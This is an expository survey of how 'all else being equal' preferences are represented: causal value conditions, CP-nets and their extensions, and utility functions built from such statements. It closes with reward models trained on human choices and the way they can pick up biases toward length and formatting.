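In one set of attributes, fresh air is good in itself, while in the other it isn't a factor and the window matters only through its effect on the temperature and its combination with the heater. Knowing the exact utility of every outcome would not show which set was fundamental. Keeney's diagnosis therefore needs information that preferences over outcomes don't contain, such as a person's reasons or how the room works.

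### Using causes to choose the attributes

Vassend (2026) proposes in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* that knowledge of causes should constrain which values can depend on each other. A headache pill is worth more to someone with a headache because they believe it relieves headaches. If they learned that the pill has no effect, its value to them should no longer depend on whether they have a headache.

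The proposal uses a graph with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. It defines the conditional value of x given y as whatever x adds when y is already present:

u(x | y) = u(x, y) − u(y)

Vassend's condition requires that, once a variable's direct effects are given, the value it adds depends on nothing else in the graph, except possibly its own causes. In the main example, an antibiotic can relieve a patient's symptoms but can also cause an adverse reaction, and some patients have a risk factor that makes the reaction more likely. The risk factor is a good reason to hesitate before giving the drug. But if we already know whether the patient got better and whether they had a reaction, the risk factor no longer affects the value of having given the drug.

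In the room, the window and the heater both directly affect the temperature. Given the temperature, an open window adds 2 to utility whether the heater is on or off, so the formula satisfies the condition. This supports holding the temperature fixed, not the heater, when we ask what an open window is worth in itself. The condition applies only to variables that can have causes or effects. That presumably excludes "heating an open room", because an open window is part of what the phrase means, not a cause of it.

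Vassend stresses that the condition constrains conditional values, not expected utilities. Even if we know what an open window is worth in itself, we still have to consider the heater when deciding whether to open it, because the heater affects how warm the room will be afterwards.

The condition works only if the graph includes every shared effect of any two variables in it, a requirement that Vassend calls value sufficiency. For example, someone might judge that the value of drinking orange juice doesn't depend on the medication they take, but they would have to revise that judgement if they learned that the two interact to produce a nasty side effect. The graph had left out this shared effect, so it didn't show that the values of juice and medication were connected. A description of the room that lists only the window and the heater also leaves out a shared effect.

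When someone discovers a missing side effect, they add it to the graph, decide how bad it is, and reconsider only the values of its direct causes, the juice and the medication. The value of toast can stay as it was. The graph also reduces the number of judgements a person must make. Twenty yes-or-no variables have more than a million combinations, but if no variable has more than three direct effects, Vassend's rough upper bound is 20 × 2⁴ = 320 judgements.

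Vassend derives the condition from three assumptions. The most contentious, which comes from causal decision theory, is that the value of an intervention depends only on its effects, and other things matter only if they influence those effects. Some ordinary preferences conflict with this. A parent may want two children to receive equally good presents even if neither ever finds out what the other got. The value of one present then depends on the other, although the inequality has no effect on anyone. Vassend claims only that rational decisions should often respect the condition, not that every preference must obey it, and allows a state's history to affect its value.

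When preferences satisfy value sufficiency, a designer doesn't have to guess which attributes a speaker had in mind, but must know what the window, the heater and everything else on the list cause together. Vassend calls this condition "a tentative modeling assumption" whose adequacy depends on empirical facts. The theory also assumes a single given graph, and leaves causal loops and uncertainty about the graph for later work. A thermostat creates such a loop because the heater changes the temperature, which in turn switches the heater on or off. The modeller can avoid the loop by treating the temperature at each moment as a separate variable.

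Even a designer who knew all the causes would have to choose which shared effects to include, since two events in the same house have countless effects in common, most of them trivial. Vassend's procedure starts from the variables that someone considers relevant and adds a shared effect when it turns out to be important. A robot that serves breakfast can use this procedure to revise its goals once it learns about the interaction between juice and medication, but until then serving juice will look like an improvement, all else being equal.

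## Conditional preference networks

One repair Wellman and Doyle suggested was to state goals conditionally, as in "if the heater is on, the window should be open". Conditional preference networks, or CP-nets, organise such statements in a graph. Boutilier and colleagues introduced them in 1999 and published a full account in 2004. They wanted a format that ordinary users could fill in and that let a program draw conclusions from their answers.

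### Variables, parents and tables

A CP-net has one node for each attribute, or "variable" in the CP-net literature. For each attribute, the person names the other attributes that can affect how they rank its values. These are its parents, and an arrow runs from each parent to the attribute. The arrows show only what a preference depends on, whereas the arrows in Vassend's graphs run from causes to effects.

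Each attribute also has a conditional preference table, with a row for every combination of its parents' values. The row ranks the attribute's own values for that combination, all else being equal. In the standard example of Boutilier and colleagues, a diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup, and the soup determines which wine they prefer. If A ≻ B means that A is strictly better than B, the tables are:

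| Attribute | Parent's value | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Soup | (no parent) | fish ≻ vegetable |
| Wine | fish soup | white ≻ red |
| Wine | vegetable soup | red ≻ white |

Every table also asserts a form of preferential independence. Let z be a setting of an attribute's parents, x₁ and x₂ two of the attribute's values, and y₁ and y₂ any two settings of everything else on the list. Then:

x₁y₁z ≽ x₂y₁z if and only if x₁y₂z ≽ x₂y₂z.

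Once the parents' values are known, no other variable can change the ranking. If the dinner also had a dessert, the wine table would rank white higher with fish soup whatever the dessert. The soup has no parents, so its table ranks fish soup higher whatever the wine.

This independence keeps the tables small. For twenty yes-or-no attributes with at most three parents each, the tables have at most 20 × 2³ = 160 rows, while a full ranking would cover more than a million outcomes.

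### How three statements rank four dinners

The soup table compares dinners with the same wine. It ranks fish soup with white above vegetable soup with white, and fish soup with red above vegetable soup with red. The wine table compares dinners with the same soup. It ranks fish soup with white above fish soup with red, and vegetable soup with red above vegetable soup with white.

Three of these four comparisons form a chain:

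fish with white ≻ fish with red ≻ vegetable with red ≻ vegetable with white

By transitivity, the chain ranks all six pairs of dinners. Two unconditional preferences would have left one pair unranked, as the preferences about pay and hours did.

In the middle of the chain, the network ranks fish soup with red wine, which has the wrong wine, above vegetable soup with red wine, which has the wrong soup but the right wine for it. This is surprising because the diner never said that the soup matters more than the wine. Boutilier and colleagues found that, in general, going against a parent's preference is worse than going against a child's, if everything else is as preferred.

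The priority arises because the soup table holds the wine fixed. The two dinners in the middle differ only in their soup, so the soup table ranks them. The table doesn't reflect that changing the soup also turns the right wine into the wrong one.

Someone could say "I prefer fish soup, and white wine with fish but red with vegetables" and still reject this ranking. Suppose a diner gives a matching wine 3 points and fish soup 1 point. Fish soup with white is then worth 4, vegetable soup with red 3, fish soup with red 1, and vegetable soup with white 0. This diner would truthfully tell a waiter that they prefer fish soup, because they expect to get a wine that suits it. But if red wine had already been served, they would rather have vegetable soup. Their preference about soup depends on the wine, so the soup table is wrong for them.

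Longer networks leave some pairs unranked. In a second example from Boutilier and colleagues, the diner also prefers a meat main course to a fish one. They want fish soup with a meat main course but vegetable soup with a fish one, to avoid two fish courses. The wine still depends on the soup. The tables for this network have five rows and rank 27 of the 28 pairs of dinners, whereas three unconditional preferences rank only 19.

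In the remaining pair, both dinners have vegetable soup, but one has meat with white wine and the other has fish with red wine. The first violates the soup and wine preferences, and the second violates only the main course preference. A parent's preference has priority over one child's, but the network doesn't determine whether it outweighs two preferences further down. Deciding that would require statements of importance or numerical utilities.

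### Finding the best outcome

If a network has no cycles, meaning that no path of arrows leads from an attribute back to itself, a program can find the best outcome in a single sweep:

1. Put the attributes in an order in which every parent comes before its children.
2. Go through them in that order, giving each attribute the value that its table ranks highest for the parents' values already chosen.

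For the three-course dinner, the program sweeps through the attributes and chooses meat, then fish soup because the main course is meat, and then white wine because the soup is fish. If the kitchen has run out of fish soup, the program fixes the soup as vegetable and sweeps through the other attributes. It chooses meat and red wine, which make the best dinner with vegetable soup.

The method works because no step can make the outcome worse. Changing each attribute in turn to its best value, given its parents, leads to the same final dinner from any starting dinner, so the final dinner is at least as good as every other. The number of steps grows only in proportion to the number of attributes.

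Researchers at Ben-Gurion University used the sweep to lay out medical records on a screen. In an example that Boutilier and colleagues describe, a physician specifies preferences for six components, including a CT scan, X-rays from two years and written notes. The system first hides the CT scan, so it shows the newer X-ray in a processed form. When a viewer opens part of the scan, the system fixes that choice and sweeps again, replacing the processed X-ray with the plain one and adding a summary of the notes. If the viewer then hides the newer X-ray, the system also hides the old one and shows the old notes instead. Each request concerns one component, but the system may rearrange all the others, because the physician's preferences rank layouts without requiring any component to stay as it was.

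A sweep can handle fixed values, such as "the soup must be vegetable", but not a restriction that links several attributes, such as a budget for the whole meal. With such a restriction, a program may have to search the possible outcomes and compare them.

### Comparing two outcomes

Outcome A dominates outcome B if A is better in every ranking that fits the tables. To test this, a program starts from B and looks for a chain of improvements that leads to A. Each step changes one attribute to a value that its table ranks higher, given the current values of its parents. Boutilier and colleagues prove that, in a network without cycles, A dominates B exactly when such a chain exists.

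One of their examples is an evening outfit. The wearer prefers a black jacket to a white one and black trousers to white ones. If the jacket and trousers are the same colour, a red shirt is better, and if they differ, a white shirt is better. Suppose we want to know whether a black jacket, white trousers and a white shirt are better than a white jacket, white trousers and a red shirt:

1. Start with the white jacket, white trousers and red shirt.
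2. Change the jacket to black, which its table always ranks higher.
3. The jacket and trousers now differ in colour, so change the shirt to white.

This gives the first outfit, so it dominates the second. But the order of the changes matters. If the program had begun by changing the trousers to black, which is also an improvement, it could never have changed them back and would have had to start over.

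Some chains must change the same attribute several times. Boutilier and colleagues construct a network of five yes-or-no attributes, arranged in a single line, where the shortest chain between two of the outcomes has nine steps. With 21 attributes, the same construction needs a chain of 121 steps.

The intermediate outcomes don't have to be available. Fish soup with white wine dominates vegetable soup with red wine only through fish soup with red wine, which the restaurant might not serve.

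Sometimes a program needs only an order that doesn't contradict the tables, for example to list products in a shop, and this is much easier to find. For any two outcomes, the program can find at least one permissible order by comparing the attributes on which they differ but whose ancestors all have the same values in both outcomes. If one outcome has the better value on all of these attributes, the program can list it first. Sorting m outcomes over n attributes takes time roughly proportional to nm².

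For the unranked pair of dinners, this method puts the dinner with the meat main course first, because the main course has no parents. The tables are consistent with both that order and its reverse. A customer who sees one dinner above the other on a list cannot tell whether the tables imply that order or merely allow it.

### How hard the comparisons are

How hard it is to test dominance depends on the shape of the graph. The first four rows of this table give the results of Boutilier and colleagues for n yes-or-no attributes, and the last row gives a later result.

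| Shape of the network | Difficulty of testing dominance |
|---|---|
| Tree: each attribute has at most one parent, and there are no cycles | At most about n² steps |
| Polytree: no loops even if we ignore the direction of the arrows | Polynomial, if the number of parents is limited |
| At most one directed path between any two attributes | NP-complete |
| Any network without cycles | At least as hard as the NP-complete case |
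| Cycles allowed | PSPACE-complete |

Polynomial problems remain manageable as they grow. NP-complete problems are the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and nobody knows a method that solves all of them quickly. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes, and most computer scientists believe they are harder than NP-complete problems.

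In a tree, the program never has to undo a choice. It sets aside attributes at the bottom that already have their final values, improves the lowest remaining attribute it can, and repeats. If it runs out of possible improvements before every attribute has its final value, the answer is no. This method fails for the evening outfit because the shirt has two parents, and improving the wrong one first leads to a dead end.

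To prove that the third case is NP-complete, Boutilier and colleagues turned logic puzzles into CP-nets. Each true-or-false variable in the puzzle becomes a pair of attributes, and whichever attribute is improved first determines whether the variable is true or false. Each condition becomes an attribute that can improve only while the choices satisfy that condition. A chain of improvements from start to finish exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so finding such a chain is as hard as solving the puzzle.

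The proofs also use a close connection with planning. In STRIPS, a classic language for planning problems, each action has preconditions and effects. We can turn each row of a preference table into such actions. For instance, "with fish soup, white is better than red" becomes an action whose preconditions are fish soup and red wine and whose effect is to replace the red wine with white. A chain of improvements from B to A is then a plan that starts at B and has A as its goal.

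Wellman and Doyle had used preferences to explain what a planner's goals mean. In *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets*, Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues (2008) instead used planning to study preferences, and showed that comparing two outcomes can be as hard as planning. Researchers already knew that deciding whether a STRIPS problem has a plan is PSPACE-complete. Translating such problems into CP-nets proves that testing dominance, which means deciding whether one outcome is preferred to another, is also PSPACE-complete when cycles are allowed, even if every attribute has only two values.

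These results describe the worst cases, but many comparisons are easy. If the supposedly better dinner has a fish main course and the other has meat, a program can answer no at once, because no improvement changes meat to fish. *A Knowledge Compilation Map for Conditional Preference Statements-based Languages* (Fargier and Mengin, 2021) extended the analysis to other questions, such as whether two sets of conditional preferences are equivalent.

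A network can also represent the preferences of several people, each with their own tables. *Complexity Results for Preference Aggregation over (m)CP-nets* (Lukasiewicz and Malizia, 2018) gives an example in which three people share a dinner. All of them prefer meat with red wine to fish with red wine, so the first dominates the second by unanimity. Only two of the three prefer meat with red wine to meat with white, so the first dominates the second by majority but not by unanimity. For networks without cycles in which chains of improvements stay fairly short, Lukasiewicz and Malizia prove that testing either kind of dominance is NP-complete, so adding people makes this comparison no harder in principle. But deciding whether any outcome is unbeaten by majority vote belongs to a class thought to be harder than NP.

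### Cycles and contradictions

A network without cycles always has at least one ranking that fits it. We can build one by taking an attribute with no parents and ranking the outcomes by its value, best first. We then remove that attribute and repeat the process within each group of outcomes that shared a value. The resulting ranking gives the first attribute absolute priority, which the person may not want, but it shows that the tables don't contradict one another.

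In a network with cycles, the tables can be consistent or inconsistent. Goldsmith and colleagues describe a diner who prefers red wine with meat and meat with red wine, but white wine with fish and fish with white wine. The wine and the main course are therefore parents of each other. These preferences are consistent. Both matching dinners are better than both mismatched ones, and the network doesn't rank the matching dinners against each other. No network without cycles expresses exactly these preferences.

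The four conditional goals for the room with a window and a heater have the same structure, and so do the preferences of the diner who cares more about matching wine than about soup.

A small change to the statements about the room makes them inconsistent:

- If the window is open, I prefer the heater on.
- If the heater is on, I prefer the window shut.
- If the window is shut, I prefer the heater off.
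- If the heater is off, I prefer the window open.

Each statement sounds reasonable. The first is about keeping warm, the second about not wasting heat, the third about saving money and the fourth about fresh air. Together, however, they imply that every outcome is better than itself. A robot that starts with the window open and the heater off will turn the heater on, shut the window, turn the heater off and open the window again, returning to its starting point through steps that the tables all rank as improvements.

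A similar contradiction can arise without a cycle in the graph if the person is indifferent about something. Suppose a diner doesn't mind which soup they have but wants white wine with fish soup and red with vegetable soup. If the soup table records the two soups as equally good, all else being equal, we get:

fish with white ≻ fish with red ∼ vegetable with red ≻ vegetable with white ∼ fish with white

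Here ∼ means "equally good". These preferences imply that fish soup with white wine is better than itself, so no ranking can satisfy them. Boutilier and colleagues conclude that nobody with these preferences about wine can be indifferent about the soup, all else being equal. The diner presumably meant that the soup doesn't matter as long as the wine suits it, but the preference table compares the soups with the wine held fixed.

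Boutilier and colleagues thought cycles would be uncommon, because all the attributes in a cycle must be equally important. They suggested merging such attributes into one, although this makes the tables larger. For example, if wine and main course were merged, the person would rank four combinations directly. Goldsmith and colleagues replied that networks without cycles can't capture people's preferences even in some simple settings, such as the meal with matching wine.

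Goldsmith and colleagues prove that checking for contradictions is PSPACE-complete, as is testing dominance. *Checking Consistency of CP-Theory Preferences in Polynomial Time* (Rauer, Basu and Honavar, 2025) gives a quick test that settles some cases for CP-theories, which extend CP-nets with statements such as "a window seat is better than an aisle seat, regardless of the airline". The test first requires that no situation make the same value of an attribute both better and worse. It then draws the graph and removes each arrow that starts at an attribute appearing in the relevant conditions with only one of its values, unless a "regardless" statement also requires the arrow. If the remaining graph has no cycles, the preferences are consistent.

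For example, suppose someone says only "if the heater is on, I prefer the window open" and "if the window is shut, I prefer the heater on". Each attribute depends on the other, but only one value of each appears as a condition. The test removes both arrows and correctly finds the statements consistent. It can't show that the preferences about meat and red wine are consistent, although they are, because both values appear as conditions there. Statements that pass the test are always consistent, but those that fail it may be consistent too.

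### Learning a network by asking questions

People may not know which of their preferences depend on which others. In *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks*, Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles (2018) showed how a program can find out by asking people only to compare two outcomes that differ in one attribute. They preferred these questions because they thought it unreasonable to show users a whole network and expect them to say whether it was right.

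Their simplest method is for yes-or-no attributes with at most one parent each. To learn about the wine, the program asks twice which wine the person prefers, first with every other attribute at its first value and then with every other attribute at its second. If the answers match, the wine has no parent. If they differ, it has one, and the program finds it by repeatedly halving the list of candidates.

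Suppose the other attributes are the soup, the main course, the time and the place:

| Question | Soup | Main course | Time | Place | Preferred wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fish | meat | lunch | indoors | white |
| 2 | vegetable | fish | evening | outdoors | red |
| 3 | fish | meat | evening | outdoors | white |
| 4 | fish | fish | lunch | indoors | white |

The first two answers differ, so the wine has a parent. The third question changes the time and place but not the food, and the answer is still white, so the parent must be the soup or the main course. The fourth question changes only the main course, and the answer is white again, so the parent is the soup.

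Alanazi and colleagues prove that this method takes at most 2n + e log₂ n questions, where n is the number of attributes and e the number of arrows. With 16 attributes and the maximum of 15 arrows, that is 32 + 15 × 4 = 92 questions, compared with 16 × 2¹⁵ = 524,288 pairs of outcomes that differ in a single attribute. The method is close to the best possible, since any method that asks only about such pairs needs at least 2n questions in the worst case. If the person may have no preference in some rows of the tables, the maximum doubles.

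The method relies on each attribute having at most one parent. In the evening outfit example, suppose a red shirt is better when the jacket and trousers match, so the shirt has two parents. The program would first ask about the shirt with a black jacket and black trousers, then with a white jacket and white trousers. The wearer would answer "red" both times, and the program would wrongly conclude that they always prefer a red shirt. Alanazi and colleagues also give a method for attributes with more parents, but it needs more questions, and someone must still set the maximum number of parents in advance.

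Learning from choices people have already made is harder because the options usually differ in several ways. A diner who chooses fish soup with white wine over vegetable soup with white wine reveals a preference about soup. If the alternative were vegetable soup with red wine, the diner might care about either the soup or the wine. Alanazi and colleagues cite an earlier result by Dimopoulos and colleagues that even networks without cycles, in which each attribute has few parents, cannot be learned efficiently from arbitrary comparisons, though they can be when the options differ in only one attribute.

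### CP-nets in agents

Goals often leave details open. *Preference-Based Goal Refinement in BDI Agents* (Mohajeriparizi, Sileno and van Engers, 2022) uses an extended form of CP-nets to fill them in. BDI (belief-desire-intention) agents are programs that store beliefs and goals and choose from a library of prepared plans. In the paper's example, an agent receives the goal of ordering a meal at a restaurant, but the goal specifies neither the restaurant nor the meal. The agent believes that there are two restaurants, one French and one Italian, and eight possible meals, and that it is already in the French restaurant.

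By default, such an agent takes the first option that its plans allow. Here it would walk to the Italian restaurant and order vegetable soup, fish and white wine. When given preferences, it first applies the rule that staying where it is is better than moving, whatever the meal. It then prefers fish as the main course because it is in the French restaurant, vegetable soup because the main course is fish, and red wine because the soup is vegetable.

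The preference for fish depends on where the agent is, although the restaurant is not an attribute of the meal. Mohajeriparizi and colleagues let any belief serve as a condition, so the agent's preferences can change as it learns more. They point out that this can create contradictions. An agent that believed it was in both restaurants at once would prefer both fish to meat and meat to fish.

Their program counts a meal as most preferred if no single statement ranks another available meal above it. This works when all eight meals are available, because for every meal except the best, a single statement ranks some other meal above it. But suppose the main course is meat and the kitchen can serve only fish soup with white wine or vegetable soup with red. The first is better, but showing this takes two steps, through fish soup with red wine, which is not available. The program would treat both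 meals as most preferred and order whichever came first.

### Language models and stated preferences

Language models could answer some of the questions that a program would otherwise ask a person. In *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025), students describe in their own words which courses they want, and a language model uses the description to answer comparison questions for them. The model often made mistakes when asked directly, particularly when the description was long and mentioned many courses. Making it reason in structured steps reduced these mistakes.

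The study does not use CP-nets, but its comparison questions resemble those that Alanazi and colleagues use to learn them. Combining the two would be difficult mainly because a short description leaves most comparisons open. A student who writes "I want mornings free" has not said whether they prefer an afternoon statistics course to a morning history course. If the model must choose one anyway, its guess will enter the CP-net's tables as if the student had stated it.

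*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether models recognise such gaps. It distinguishes questions that the stated preferences settle from questions that they leave undetermined. The tests range from looking up a single preference to constructing a solution for a whole group, with 10 to 100 or more agents or items. They cover GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an open-weight model. A model that filled in a CP-net from conversation would need this ability, because it would have to leave a row blank when the person had not expressed a preference.

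### Attributes that are not on the list

Boutilier and colleagues designed CP-nets for a single decision whose results are certain. The tables for soup and wine rank all four dinners, but they don't determine whether vegetable soup with red wine is better than an even chance of the best dinner or the worst. They also don't cover a series of decisions, where using the fish for tonight's soup leaves none for tomorrow.

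The format also assumes a fixed list of attributes. As with von Wright's vocabulary, an attribute that isn't on the list is not held equal, because the network cannot represent it.

Suppose a restaurant offers fish soup with white wine for €90 and with red wine for €30. The network lists only soup and wine, so it ranks the €90 dinner higher, and would do so at any price. For everything outside the list, a CP-net therefore works like the strong interpretation that "all else being equal" was meant to replace, under which every dinner of fish soup and white wine is better than every dinner of fish soup and red wine.

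If the designer instead adds price as an attribute but leaves its table blank, no change of price counts as an improvement, so no chain of improvements can connect dinners at different prices. The €90 dinner and the €30 dinner become incomparable, and a program has a reason to ask the diner which they prefer.

This protection makes it harder to choose. With a blank table for price, the sweep finds a best dinner for each price instead of a single best dinner, and none of them dominates another. Ten yes-or-no attributes with blank tables would leave 2¹⁰ = 1,024 undominated outcomes where there had been one. A designer who lists everything that might matter, without finding out what the person prefers, will have a program that rarely ranks a bad outcome above a good one but can seldom choose between outcomes.

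## From all-else-equal statements to trade-offs and numbers

Suppose a person prefers higher pay and shorter hours, all else being equal, and has two job offers. Job A pays €50,000 a year for 45 hours a week, and job B pays €48,000 for 35 hours. These preferences leave the two offers incomparable. This matters because, as Brafman, Domshlak and Shimony (2011) point out in *On Graphical Modeling of Preference and Importance*, budgets and other limits often rule out the best combination. An agent that must still choose needs information about trade-offs, and there are several ways to supply it.

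### Saying which attribute matters more

The simplest addition is a statement such as "pay is more important than hours", which ranks job A above job B. Brafman, Domshlak and Shimony add such statements to CP-nets and call the result TCP-nets, for "tradeoff-enhanced" CP-nets.

In their definition, two attributes X and Y must be preferentially independent of each other once everything else is fixed. Let x₁ be a better value of X than x₂, let yₐ and y_b be any two values of Y, and let w be any setting of the other attributes. X is more important than Y if, in every such case,

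x₁yₐw ≻ x₂y_bw.

Because w is the same on both sides, the statement about pay and hours still doesn't rank two jobs that also differ in their commute.

The definition is strict, because it applies even when yₐ is the worst value of Y and y_b is the best. If pay is more important than hours in this sense, a job with €50,000 and 80 hours is better than one with €49,999 and 35 hours. Few people who call pay "more important" would accept that. The problem is smaller for yes-or-no attributes. "The vase is more important than coffee" ranks an intact vase without coffee above a broken vase with coffee, which is probably what the speaker meant.

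Importance can also depend on other attributes. In *Compact Value-Function Representations for Qualitative Preferences*, Brafman, Domshlak and Kogan (2012) describe a smoker who likes business class and likes a stopover on daytime flights. The stopover is more important on KLM, because the traveller enjoys the casino at Amsterdam's airport, but business class is more important on British Airways, because the smoking areas at Heathrow are depressing.

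Importance statements in TCP-nets compare only two attributes at a time, because the designers thought people would find longer comparisons unnatural. A person therefore can't use one to say that short hours and a short commute together matter more than pay, although neither does alone.

### Letting some attributes vary

Wilson (2004), in *Extending CP-nets with stronger conditional preference statements*, offers a more flexible kind of statement, which leads to the CP-theories mentioned earlier. In the notation of *Logical Conditional Preference Theories* (2015), it looks like this:

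u : x ≻ x′ [W]

A preference statement can have the form "in situation u, value x is better than x′ whatever values the attributes in W take, as long as all remaining attributes are the same." In the previous section's example of a three-course dinner, one pair was unranked: vegetable soup with meat and white wine, and vegetable soup with fish and red wine. The statement "with vegetable soup, meat is better than fish, regardless of the wine" ranks the first dinner higher. Here u is vegetable soup and W contains only the wine.

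If W is empty, the statement is an ordinary row of a CP-net. If W contains every other attribute, the statement has the strong interpretation, but only in situation u. W is therefore the opposite of van Benthem and colleagues' list Γ, which contains the things to hold constant.

Each statement concerns two particular values, so it can avoid the extreme consequences of an importance statement. Someone can say that €50,000 is better than €30,000, whatever the hours, without implying that one extra euro is worth 45 more hours a week.

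However, "regardless" makes it easier for preferences to contradict each other, just as the strong interpretation did for someone who wants both coffee and an intact vase. Wilson gives simple conditions that guarantee consistency, and a program can still find the best outcomes efficiently when those conditions hold.

### Putting numbers on preferences

The most familiar way to settle trade-offs is an additive utility function, which gives each attribute a score and adds the scores up. For the two jobs, suppose each weekly hour of work counts as much as a fixed amount of annual pay:

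| Value of one weekly hour | Job A | Job B | Better job |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100 | 50,000 − 4,500 = 45,500 | 48,000 − 3,500 = 44,500 | A |
| €300 | 50,000 − 13,500 = 36,500 | 48,000 − 10,500 = 37,500 | B |

The jobs are equally good when an hour is worth €200. Both rows are consistent with the original preferences for higher pay and shorter hours. Unlike the importance statement, the score lets a large saving in hours outweigh a small loss of pay, but someone has to supply the exchange rate between hours and pay.

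Using an additive function also means assuming that each attribute's contribution doesn't depend on the others. Suppose a person wants coffee, an intact vase and an open window, all else being equal, and is never indifferent between two outcomes. Of the 48 rankings of the eight outcomes that fit these three preferences, additive scores can produce only 12. For instance, they can't represent the preferences of someone who would choose coffee over an open window when the vase is intact but an open window over coffee when it is broken.

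Numerical tables can allow for some dependence between attributes. *UCP-Networks* (Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman, 2013) replaces the rankings in a CP-net's tables with numbers. Each table gives a score to each value of an attribute for every combination of its parents' values, and an outcome's utility is the sum of its scores. To compare two outcomes, a program only has to look up and add their scores instead of searching for a chain of improvements. If the scores measure strength of preference, the program can also compare gambles.

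The numbers must respect the "all else being equal" statements in the network. Improving a parent can turn a child's good value into a bad one, so the gain from the parent must be at least as large as the combined losses of its children. In the dinner example, let the right wine for the soup score 1, the right soup for the main course 2, and meat m, with 0 for the alternatives. Changing fish to meat can cost 2 points on the soup, so m must be more than 2 for meat to be strictly better. The unranked dinners then score as follows:

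| Dinner | Main course | Soup | Wine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable soup, meat, white wine | m | 0 | 0 | m |
| Vegetable soup, fish, red wine | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

If m is 2.5, the fish dinner is better, and if m is 4, the meat dinner is better. Both values fit everything the diner has said.

Some preferences don't fit any UCP-net. Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman give an example with two yes-or-no attributes, in which the two matching combinations are worth 9 and 8 and the two mismatched ones 1 and 2. The dependence is circular, as in the preferences about matching wine and main course, and merging the two attributes again solves the problem.

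A program can find the numbers for the user. Brafman, Domshlak and Kogan prove that every CP-net without cycles has at least one set of numbers that fits it. Their program writes each preference as an inequality between unknown scores and picks any solution. In a prototype for booking flights, it ranks the available flights by its first solution, which is partly a guess, and shows the user the top few. The user either stops or marks the best flight shown. Marking a flight adds new inequalities and the program solves again, so the user can correct the scores before booking. The prototype typically found the best flight within very few rounds.

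### McGeachie and Doyle's construction

McGeachie and Doyle (2002), in *Utility Functions for Ceteris Paribus Preferences*, showed how to build a utility function directly from a list of "all else being equal" statements about yes-or-no attributes. The procedure has four steps:

1. List the attributes that the statements mention and ignore all others.
2. Write each statement as a pair of patterns, where 1 means yes, 0 means no and an asterisk means "either, but the same on both sides".
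3. Draw a graph with a node for each combination of values and an arrow from the better to the worse outcome in every pair that fits a pattern.
4. Give each node a number, so that the numbers fall along every arrow.

With coffee, vase and window as the attributes, "coffee is better than no coffee" becomes 1∗∗ ≻ 0∗∗. The asterisks stand for the values of vase and window, which can each be 0 or 1, so this statement adds four arrows, one for each combination. If the statements are consistent, the arrows don't form a loop and the last step is always possible.

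There are many ways to choose the numbers, and McGeachie and Doyle describe four. They illustrate them with seven outcomes. The statements rank m₁ above m₂, m₃ above m₄, and m₄ above both m₅ and m₆. They don't mention m₇ at all. The scores of three of the outcomes are:

| Method | Score of an outcome | m₁ | m₃ | m₇ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimising | Length of the longest path down from it | 1 | 2 | 0 |
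| Descendant | Number of outcomes below it | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Maximising | Length of the longest path in the graph, minus the longest path down to it | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Topological | Place in a single list that respects every arrow | 7 | 5 | 1 |

All four methods fit the statements, but they differ in how they order outcomes that the statements leave unordered. The first two put m₁ below m₃, the third makes them equal, and the fourth puts m₁ higher. The outcome that no statement covers ties for worst under the first two methods and ties for best under the third. It comes last under the fourth, but only because of the list chosen for the example, and another valid list would put it first. McGeachie and Doyle write of such unrelated outcomes that "we may order them as convenient".

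That is reasonable if the program needs the numbers only to recover the stated preferences quickly. But an agent that maximises the function will also act on the rankings that were added for convenience. For the three preferences about coffee, the vase and the window, the descendant method gives coffee and an open window with a broken vase a score of 3, because three outcomes are below it. It gives an intact vase with no coffee and a shut window a score of 1. A robot using these scores would break the vase to get coffee and fresh air, although its owner might value the vase far more than both.

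The graph has 2ᴺ nodes for N attributes, so it quickly becomes too large to use. *Recompiling Utility Functions in a Changing World* (McGeachie, 2005) describes a version that divides the attributes into groups, builds a small graph for each, and adds the groups' scores with weights. It treats attributes as independent unless the statements show a preference reversing, as when someone wants an umbrella in the rain but not in good weather. If the preferences within each group form no loops, any positive weights will work, and the program sets them all to 1. Otherwise it writes inequalities for the weights and picks a solution. When a person's statements don't mention dependence or importance, the program therefore assumes independence and may weight the groups equally.

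People can reduce this guesswork by stating trade-offs. In *The Local Geometry of Multiattribute Tradeoff Preferences* (McGeachie, 2007), someone choosing paint can tell a program that colour is five times as important as price. The program takes this to mean that utility rises five times as fast when colour improves as when price improves. These rates depend on the units, so the same statement means something different when price is measured in cents rather than dollars.

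### Scores learned from people's choices

Developers of language models often skip stated preferences and learn a score from examples. A reward model is a program that gives a number to each answer to a question. Its training data are pairs of answers, with a record of which one a person preferred. The usual method, named after Bradley and Terry, assumes that the probability of preferring answer A₁ to answer A₂ depends only on the difference between their scores s₁ and s₂:

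P(A₁ ≻ A₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being chosen, and an answer that leads by one point has a probability of about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Developers then train a language model to write answers that score highly. Because the reward model gives every answer a score, any two answers can be compared.

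A choice between two ordinary answers is not an "all else being equal" preference, because the answers usually differ in accuracy, detail, tone, length and layout at once. *BA-DPO* (2026) reports that one answer is longer than the other in 99.5% of the comparisons in MultiPref, a collection of human judgements. In the 26.4% of comparisons where only one answer counts as formatted, the formatted answer wins with estimated odds of about 2.7 to 1. People may like formatting, or they may like careful answers, which writers may format more often. The choices alone don't show which explanation is right, and a reward model can fit those choices by rewarding the formatting.

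A matched pair of answers differs in only one respect, so a choice between them works like an "all else being equal" statement. If two answers have the same length and style but only one is correct, a preference for the correct one can't be due to length or style. However, a single pair shows this for only one combination of other features, and a general preference for correct answers has to hold for every combination.

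*Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes RM-Bench, a test of reward models that uses pairs of this kind. A language model rewrites each answer in plainer styles, so that each has three versions: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. Pairing each version of the better answer with each version of the worse one produces nine comparisons. In three of them, the two answers match in style. In the three "hard" ones, the worse answer has the more elaborate style.

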